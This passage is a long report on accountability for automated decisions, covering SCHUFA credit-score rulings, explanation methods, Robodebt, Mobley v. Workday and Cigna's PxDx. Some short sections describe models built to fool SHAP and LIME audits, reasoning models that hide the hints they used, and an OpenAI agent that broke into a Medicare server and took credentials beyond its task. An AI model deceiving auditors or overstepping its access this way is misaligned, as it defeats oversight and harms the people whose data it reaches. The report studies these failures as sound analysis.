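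For years, credit agencies and lenders could each hold the other responsible for explaining a decision. The agency only supplied a number, and the lender, who made the decision, often couldn't say how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU largely closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first chance to interpret the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The Court held that an agency makes such a decision when it automatically calculates how likely someone is to repay and lenders rely heavily on the result. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the legal duties therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender.

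The German court in Wiesbaden that had referred the case gave its own judgment in late 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* dates it to 19 November, and IHK Saarland to 19 December, which is also the date of the court's press release. SCHUFA had given the claimant a score of 85.96%, and a lender had refused her a loan. The court held that general information about scoring wasn't enough, and that the data protection authority had to make SCHUFA explain how it had arrived at her score.

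Other claimants had trouble showing that a score had determined a decision. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) required a claimant who wanted to stop SCHUFA's automated scoring to provide concrete evidence that a business had based its decision entirely, or at least mainly, on the score. A consumer can rarely know that, because the bank makes its decision internally.

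Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) made this much easier on 21 October 2026. The claimant in the leading case had received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of every score it had sent out about him in the past year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that his estimated chance of paying as agreed ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% on enquiries from the same bank, with no explanation of the difference. The table also rated types of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–".

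The BGH ruled that a claimant need only show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency can cast doubt on this. The BGH also found the letter inadequate. If the score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weighs the different types of data, and why scores for the same person differ so widely.

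But the claimant didn't win. The lower court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him, and the BGH disagreed. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must be reheard in Dresden. The BGH also saw no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically sound a score is. A consumer may therefore learn how SCHUFA calculated a score without learning how often such scores are wrong.

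Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also requires an actual decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and a lower court found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal to let customers pay later. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in June because nobody had established that the company had refused this man anything (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

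Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts") that the German rulings set a dangerous course. The courts' position is coherent, since the right exists to help people contest decisions, but it does little to help people catch mistakes early. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year has good reason to check how an agency scores them now, but under these rulings they may have to wait until they are refused.

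### One applicant and two explanations

Even an honest company has to choose what kind of explanation to give. Suppose a phone company starts every applicant at 100 points and approves anyone with at least 55. It deducts 20 points for a missed payment in the past year, 4 for a recent move, and another 12 if both apply. It also deducts 6 points for each credit card after the first. An applicant with a missed payment, a recent move and three cards gets

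100 − 20 − 4 − 12 − 12 = 52,

so the company refuses the contract.

A Shapley attribution divides the 48 lost points among the three features. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the 1950s to share out what a group of people achieve together. It starts from a reference applicant, here someone with no missed payment, no recent move and one card, who scores 100. It then switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time, notes how much the score changes at each step, and averages the results over every possible order. For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

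φ*ᵢ* = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*v*(*B* and *i*) − *v*(*B*)],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders, *B* is the set of features switched before *i*, and *v* is the score with those features switched.

The order matters because the extra 12 points for a missed payment combined with a move are attributed to whichever of the two comes later.

| Order | Missed payment | Recent move | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
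| Payment before move (3 orders) | −20 | −16 | −12 |
| Move before payment (3 orders) | −32 | −4 | −12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −26 | −10 | −12 |

Three features have only six orders, but 20 features have more than 10^18, so software usually estimates the averages.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

| Change | New score | Decision |
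|---|---|---|
| One card fewer | 58 | Approve |
| No recent move | 68 | Approve |
| No missed payment | 84 | Approve |

In the counterfactual, the smallest change in points that would have been enough for approval is one card fewer. The attribution measures what lowered the score compared with the reference applicant, and it assigns most of the reduction to the missed payment and less than half as much to the cards. Both are correct, because the smallest sufficient change need not involve the factor that lowered the score most.

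The CJEU's suggestion of telling people what would have changed the result helps an applicant who wants a phone next month. But if the company's records wrongly show a missed payment, the applicant needs to know that, and "close one credit card" would hide it. Since any of the three changes would have worked, the company could mention only the easiest one and leave out the error.

### How an attribution can mislead

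The choice of reference applicant can change an attribution. Suppose the phone company uses the same model but compares the same applicant with someone who has also moved recently. The reference score is now 96, and the 44 lost points divide into 32 for the missed payment and 12 for the cards. The move accounts for none of them, even though the company would have approved the contract without it.

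Another problem is that the method tests the model on combinations of facts that may never occur. Suppose a form asks whether the applicant is a citizen of a non-EU country, whether they hold a residence permit, and whether they have a prepaid phone. In this company's data, everyone answers the first two questions the same way. The model deducts 60 points from anyone who answers yes to both. If the two answers differ, which never happens with a real applicant, it deducts 60 points for a prepaid phone instead.

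For a non-EU citizen with a permit and a prepaid phone, compared with someone who answers no to all three questions, the Shapley values for citizenship, the permit and the phone are −20 each. This attributes a third of the reduction to a feature that has never affected a real person's score. The calculation is correct, but it averages over people who are not in the data, and a dishonest company could exploit this to make discrimination look milder.

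Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that this works on real data in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular attribution methods, and SHAP is based on Shapley values. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or gender on real records but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked like one the explanation software had made up. The real records covered 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German credit applicants. LIME mostly attributed the decisions to the harmless features. SHAP was harder to fool, but it also often understated the feature that had decided the case. The results show that an auditor can't clear a model of discrimination on the strength of an attribution. Because the attacks were deliberate, they don't show how often honest companies' attributions go wrong.

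A language model's written reasoning is also an unreliable account of how it reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

### Models simple enough to read

The phone company's points system hardly needs an explanation method, because an applicant can redo the sum. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should rest on models like this. She says a separate explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the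 model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin considers it mostly a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of missed payments. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted this about as well. Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, since it gets about a third of its predictions wrong, but the comparison shows that the courts gained little from using a secret formula. Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs and speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing on its own. Readable models can also take more work to build, and a company can't easily sell a formula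 that everyone knows.

SCHUFA has begun to test the idea on a large scale. Its six older scores, one for each industry, together used more than 250 criteria, and conference slides by Blasek (2025) describe over 100 of these as partly hard to explain. The new score uses twelve, and PwC Legal says that people should in principle be able to reproduce their own result. The new score also treats several enquiries within 28 days as one, so people are no longer marked down for comparing offers. According to SCHUFA, consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time. This prevents a customer from being shown a favourable score while the phone company sees an unfavourable one, which was the Vienna court's concern.

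SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of companies have switched from the industry scores and that around half of all customers are expected to use the new score by the end of 2026. The BGH's rulings on the old scores will therefore matter for some time. Measuring how much predictive accuracy, if any, is lost by making the score readable would require comparing the AUROC of the old and new scores on the same borrowers.

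Even the new score has confused people. In a report by vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, people describe ratings that fell from very good to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. One called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". A likely explanation is the change of model. Reading all twelve criteria does not show someone why their result differs from that of an older model with hundreds of criteria. SCHUFA could help by showing both scores side by side and explaining the largest differences.

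Readability doesn't guarantee fairness either, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a model whose workings staff could inspect and which was still biased.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Americans who are refused credit are entitled to the reasons, whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be specific and reflect the factors the lender actually considered, so "you did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. If the lender used a credit score from a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

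The duty is broader than the European one because it covers human decisions as well as automated ones and applies regardless of how much a score mattered. But it requires less detail. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short or how much it counted.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. In a points system, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Here again, the choice of reference applicant can change the reasons given. If most applicants have moved recently but most of those who just passed have not, a letter based on the second comparison could list "recent move" while one based on the first leaves it out.

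### Changing the cited factor

One way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. In the points system, removing the missed payment raises the score from 52 to 84, which changes the decision, so the missed payment passes the test. In the citizenship example, removing the prepaid phone leaves the score at 40, so the phone fails the test, even though the attribution gave it a third of the blame.

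The test can miss a factor that mattered if the tester checks only the decision. An applicant with a missed payment, a recent move and nine cards would score 16. Without the missed payment the score would rise to 48, which is still a refusal. The tester should therefore check the score as well as the decision, and change the cited factors together as well as one by one. Facts that go together in real life also have to change together. In the citizenship example, changing only the applicant's citizenship produces one of the impossible combinations and leaves the score at 40, while changing both citizenship and the permit raises it to 100.

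A lender could run this test on a random sample of refusals before sending the letters. If the cited factors made a real difference in all 200 sampled cases, the true share of false explanations would probably be below 1.5%. The test must use the same model version and settings as the original decisions, because a simplified copy might behave differently.

CK could not have run this test herself, but an authority or court with access to the model could. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data equal weight. An expert could raise each of those values by the same amount, one at a time. If the company's account was true, her score should change by the same amount each time.

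## Accountability: Australia's automated welfare debts and other systems without an owner

CK could name the company that had scored her, and a court could order it to explain. People affected by Robodebt had far more trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility for it. Under this scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. It calculated the amounts using a method that a department's own lawyers had advised against before the scheme began.

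Robodebt applied a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator, rather than machine learning. It belongs here because accountability can fail in the same way whether software is simple or complicated. The software handles far more cases than staff could review, and each organisation can assume that another has checked it. Critics had understood Robodebt's flaw by the end of 2016, so nobody could blame the failure on an opaque model.

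### How averaging invents a debt

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only their earnings for the whole year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they didn't, it demanded repayment.

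Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rules had more steps). Someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claims nothing. They then lose the job, go on benefit for the other half, and correctly report that they are earning nothing. Averaging gives

13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight,

so the person seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The supposed overpayment is 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The person owes nothing.

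More generally, if someone earns *Y* in a year, all of it outside the *k* fortnights they spend on benefit, the false debt under this rule is

0.5 × *k* × (*Y* / 26 − 100),

up to the full benefit paid. Averaging is only sure to be right for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and that students' incomes are especially uneven because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

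The rule also reversed the burden of proof. The department pursued supposed debts from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips that could be more than five years old. If they couldn't, the department treated them much as if they had admitted to the debt.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each tax year. The new plan projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's findings on Self-Employed Australia's website, this projection was mistaken because a discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment, and the 20,000 files had probably already yielded most of the real overpayments. The department was therefore extending its search to people less likely to owe anything, while using a test that produced false debts.

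### Who knew

Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) handled policy and the law. In June 2014, DHS outlined the scheme in an internal minute without mentioning any legal obstacle. DSS asked for legal advice, and in November its lawyers replied that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. SBS News reports that DSS did not pass the advice on.

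DHS knew about the legal problem anyway. In February 2015 it sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services. The Royal Commission read the minute as acknowledging that averaging would require a change in the law. Morrison told the department to develop the idea further. But the proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

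The National Anti-Corruption Commission traced the warning's disappearance to assurances from Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS. He had told DSS officials that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it, and this persuaded DSS that the scheme would be lawful. The Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure from a senior executive, and a compliance branch that knew almost nothing about social security law and didn't properly involve the department's lawyers. It thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the committee from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

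The two commissions disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had received a warning and did nothing to ensure the departments acted on it. The Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio, and that a minister has to rely on the department's checklist, which didn't say a new law was needed. That is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it also means the minister formally responsible for the scheme had little practical chance of noticing a missing warning.

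The government had a second chance in early 2017. After weeks of bad press, DHS paused the scheme and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. DSS obtained new legal advice, which the Royal Commission considered wrong and the result of pressure on the lawyer. DSS sent the Ombudsman both the new and the earlier advice, and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since the earlier advice. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. The inquiry was probably worse than no inquiry, because the departments could now cite an independent finding in their favour.

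DHS had also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operating problems. PwC had largely finished its final report when the work stopped, and DHS paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, had told PwC not to deliver it. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct, and none of the documents it obtained from PwC recorded an instruction or decision to withhold the report.

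Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. DHS did not appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. The rulings helped the people who had appealed, but DHS kept using averages to calculate everyone else's debts.

In 2018 a new head of DHS questioned the scheme's legality, but the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such matters, did not advise against it until September 2019. By then Madeleine Masterton, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, had challenged a debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, and the court declared another woman's debt unlawful.

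The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that it was "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in the scheme's legality. She also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. Some officials concealed what they knew, but many others never asked whether the scheme was legal, even though asking was part of somebody's job.

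### What it cost and who answered for it

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved the first settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and refunded the money. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020 (APRA, 2024). The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, which is less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered much more evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

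Money could not repair all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Holding individuals responsible took even longer. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After an inspector found that the Anti-Corruption Commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, the agency appointed other people to reconsider the decision. In March 2026, eleven years after Cabinet approved the scheme, it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not.

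Both officials had already retired. Neither will face trial, because key admissions they made to the Anti-Corruption Commission are not admissible in a criminal court. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions is more likely to find out what happened, but prosecutors may be unable to use the answers.

The Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the criticisms of the scheme, but said that even serious maladministration is usually not corruption. Justice Murphy had found little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, although they should have known. If the test is what officials knew, one who never asks whether a system is legal is safer than one who asks and hides the answer. Requiring officials to get a written answer would remove that advantage.

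### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

DHS is now called Services Australia. In June 2026 an intrusion by an AI agent targeted one of its websites, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of OpenAI's account. The company was training and testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, expecting it to use published figures. The model had trouble finding them and discovered a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

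Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia reported noticing the intrusion at the time. OpenAI discovered it in a review of past training runs, which it began after its agents broke into the US technology firm Hugging Face in July. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from emails tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

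| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 4 |
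| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI says it waited so that it could give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The best argument against this reason is the email itself, which was inaccurate even after four weeks of investigation. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

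Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had emailed a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day, and the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days later.

OpenAI had found activity at three other Australian bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the institute.

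OpenAI accepted responsibility. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company now knew it should give notice early, even with only some of the facts (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon called the breaches accidental and promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future.

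Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 10 November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies, including those that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review but kept the review secret. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed that Australia had "really good" protections. Outsiders can't check his claim, and the agent had needed no password to run commands on the server, though the portal was meant only to publish statistics.

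Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law. The review suggests a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's AI model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This would address the difficulty Justice Murphy described, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone knew what the system was doing. As described, though, the offence covers companies that develop AI models, so it would not apply to a department that runs a fixed rule like Robodebt.

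### A vendor that rejects applicants for its customers

OpenAI built and ran the model, so nobody could dispute whose it was. More often, one company supplies a system and another uses it, and the lawsuit Mobley v. Workday tests who is responsible then. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Workday answered that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

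In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it legally acted on their behalf. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting candidates. Lin dismissed the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

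The agency theory matters because if Workday could never be liable, Mobley would have to sue each employer separately, and none of them may have enough data to reveal a pattern. An employer sees its own applicants but usually not how the model works, and a rejected applicant sees only a series of refusals. Under the theory, employers normally remain responsible too, as companies that acted through an agent. Its weakness is that a vendor might be held liable for a choice it didn't make, because customers can configure the software differently.

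### How ownership disappears

Systems most often end up without an owner when responsibility for them is split between organisations. In Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, the Department of Social Services knew the law and the Department of Human Services knew the calculation, so each could reassure itself with a partial account from the other. The same can happen between an employer and a software vendor.

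Staff turnover makes this worse. Withnell was responsible for the customer compliance branch while DHS developed the scheme, but a new general manager took over that work in early 2016, before the public criticism began. A successor who inherits a working system has no obvious reason to recheck whether it is legal, particularly if it is documented as legal.

An organisation may also lack an inventory of what its systems are doing. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach because it had kept records, but those records covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and the company didn't look for intrusions until another company had suffered one. The Australian agency, by contrast, had a notice in its inbox but had assigned nobody to act on it at once.

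Lastly, blame can fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in a 2019 article that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its designers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A typical example is a pilot whose autopilot suddenly hands back control of the plane.

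Robodebt made welfare recipients the last human check on its debt calculations. The department had set up the calculation, but if it produced a false debt, the recipient was blamed for not sending the right payslip. Employees who must sign off a machine's decisions can be blamed for its errors in a similar way.

### Registers and named owners

A public register of automated systems is the usual remedy for missing inventories. It only creates accountability if each entry names an owner who can stop the system. An entry for Robodebt could have looked like this:

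| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a person owes money, and how much |
| Rule | Annual earnings divided by 26, unless the person supplies better evidence |
| Legal basis | A written opinion from a lawyer outside both departments |
| Owner | One job title, with a signed handover whenever the holder changes |
| Power to stop | The owner, or the head of the department |
| Reasons to stop | A tribunal ruling against the method, or too many successful appeals |

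The legal basis is the most important item here, and it has to come from outside because an owner like Withnell could have falsified every other item. The Anti-Corruption Commission similarly wants an independent legal opinion attached to any such budget proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that Cabinet papers include all legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law. It also recommends that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they didn't, so that inconvenient advice can't stay in draft.

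If the owner named in the register is junior and has no budget, the register only identifies in advance who will be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The job title listed should therefore belong to someone who can switch the system off without permission from those who benefit from its savings.

The evidence suggests that organisations don't reliably keep their registers complete. The British government made its algorithm register compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that it contained only 33 records by January 2025. Entries can also be misleading. Amsterdam's register still describes Smart Check more favourably than the published test results support.

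Australian agencies publish statements about their use of AI, and a tracker by ANU Cybernetics marks sentences that more than one agency uses. In one such sentence, agencies promise "safe, ethical, responsible and legal use". Shared wording can be true, but readers learn little from it about how a particular agency uses AI.

A register can also list every AI system an agency uses and still omit an automated system that causes harm. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* lists tools that check scanned documents and analyse customer feedback. Robodebt would not have belonged on that list, because it wasn't AI. The Royal Commission avoided this gap by making recommendations that cover automated decisions of any kind. It asked departments to say on their websites when they use automation, explain it in plain language, and release the rules so that independent experts can examine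 them.

### Logs and deadlines

If OpenAI had been obliged to report the Medicare incident within 72 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had the records but hadn't examined them. Shortening that period requires monitoring the agent while it runs. OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access.

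A deadline also needs a precise starting point, or a company can delay it by declining to call its suspicions an incident. Companies should be able to send an incomplete first notice. It could state which system the agent reached and when, list what the company doesn't yet know, and name a person the recipient can phone. The recipient also needs a duty officer, because an urgent warning is of little use in an inbox that staff open once a day.

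Australia hasn't settled these details. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, which is weaker than its headline suggests.

Logs should cover people's decisions as well as the software's actions. A dated note of who ended PwC's work, and why, would have answered a question that two commissions spent years on. The Royal Commission recommended standards for recording important decisions, a log of every communication between the Ombudsman and a department under investigation, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission reports that by February 2026 the government had carried out the recommendations on the Ombudsman and on legal advice in budget proposals.

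### Contracts and appeals

Contracts can prevent some disputes between a vendor and its customers. An employer that buys screening software should have a contract that guarantees access to the logs, error rates for different groups of applicants, notice before the vendor changes the model, and help responding to rejected applicants. A contract can also settle which company pays compensation, but it can't cancel the employer's duties to applicants. For outside reviews like PwC's, the contract could require the consultant to send the final report to an auditor as well as the department that ordered it.

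The people affected need a way to appeal, and somebody has to learn from the appeals. When Carney ruled against averaging, DHS applied each ruling only to the case at hand. The Royal Commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and also recommended publishing important first-level decisions. A sensible further rule would suspend a method after a ruling against it, until the owner either appeals the ruling or changes the method.

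Appeals have to be easy to make, but difficulties remained after the scheme ended. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that debt letters still gave little information about how a debt had arisen, and that some decisions to suspend payments were still automated.

Even a good appeals process misses false debts that people pay without arguing, perhaps because they trust the government or have lost their payslips. A department could find such errors by checking a random sample of undisputed debts against employers' fortnightly pay records. If one debt in ten was false, a sample of 50 would contain at least one false debt more than 99% of the time.

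## Oversight: doctors' review of insurance claims at Cigna

Nobody with the power to stop Robodebt answered for its errors, but at the US health insurer Cigna a named doctor signed the refusals. Many US states require this. A company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to

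300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds,

or 100 hours of review in all.

The figures come from internal company documents. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, and two others refused more than 80,000 and 63,000. Even if the first doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had less than 10 seconds per claim.

### What PxDx does

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one necessary. Software compares the codes on a medical bill with the list. If they match, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee said.

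The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse cheap claims. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often paid the claims instead. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, and it went on to add the test. A full review of each claim would have wiped out the saving.

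Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the refusals, for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, so 1,000 wrong refusals might produce 50 appeals. A congressional letter to Cigna, also reported by ProPublica, cited a success rate of about 80% for challenges to refusals of approval before treatment. That figure is a poor guide to PxDx, because PxDx handles bills after treatment and because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

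### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) called the press coverage inaccurate. Its fact sheet describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI. Cigna says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after the patient has had the treatment, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. It adds that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a refused test, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

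PxDx is a fixed rule, as Robodebt was, but a person can approve a fixed rule's output as carelessly as a model's. The 94% doesn't help Cigna much, because no doctor needed to see those claims. The dispute is about how doctors reviewed the other 6%. If the same share applied in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals were 6% of about 5 million claims.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure as inaccurate but gives no other. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even on Cigna's account, the doctors worked from little more information than the software had.

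Cigna compares PxDx to Medicare, the public insurance programme, which also rejects bills with the wrong diagnosis code. ProPublica points out that Medicare's automatic system doesn't reject them on medical grounds. The difference matters to the patient because a doctor's office can correct a wrong code, whereas a denial as "not medically necessary" overrules the doctor who ordered the test. Cigna says it automatically pays claims resubmitted with a suitable code. If the check is clerical, Cigna could say so and ask for the missing code before refusing a claim.

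### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx.

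But the court let a claim proceed that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage the court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so it has not decided whether pushing a button is all the doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

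By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients. Trial is set for 30 November 2027. The plaintiffs in a parallel Connecticut suit seek to represent patients nationwide, and Medical Economics reports that Cigna calls that suit baseless.

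### How review becomes a formality

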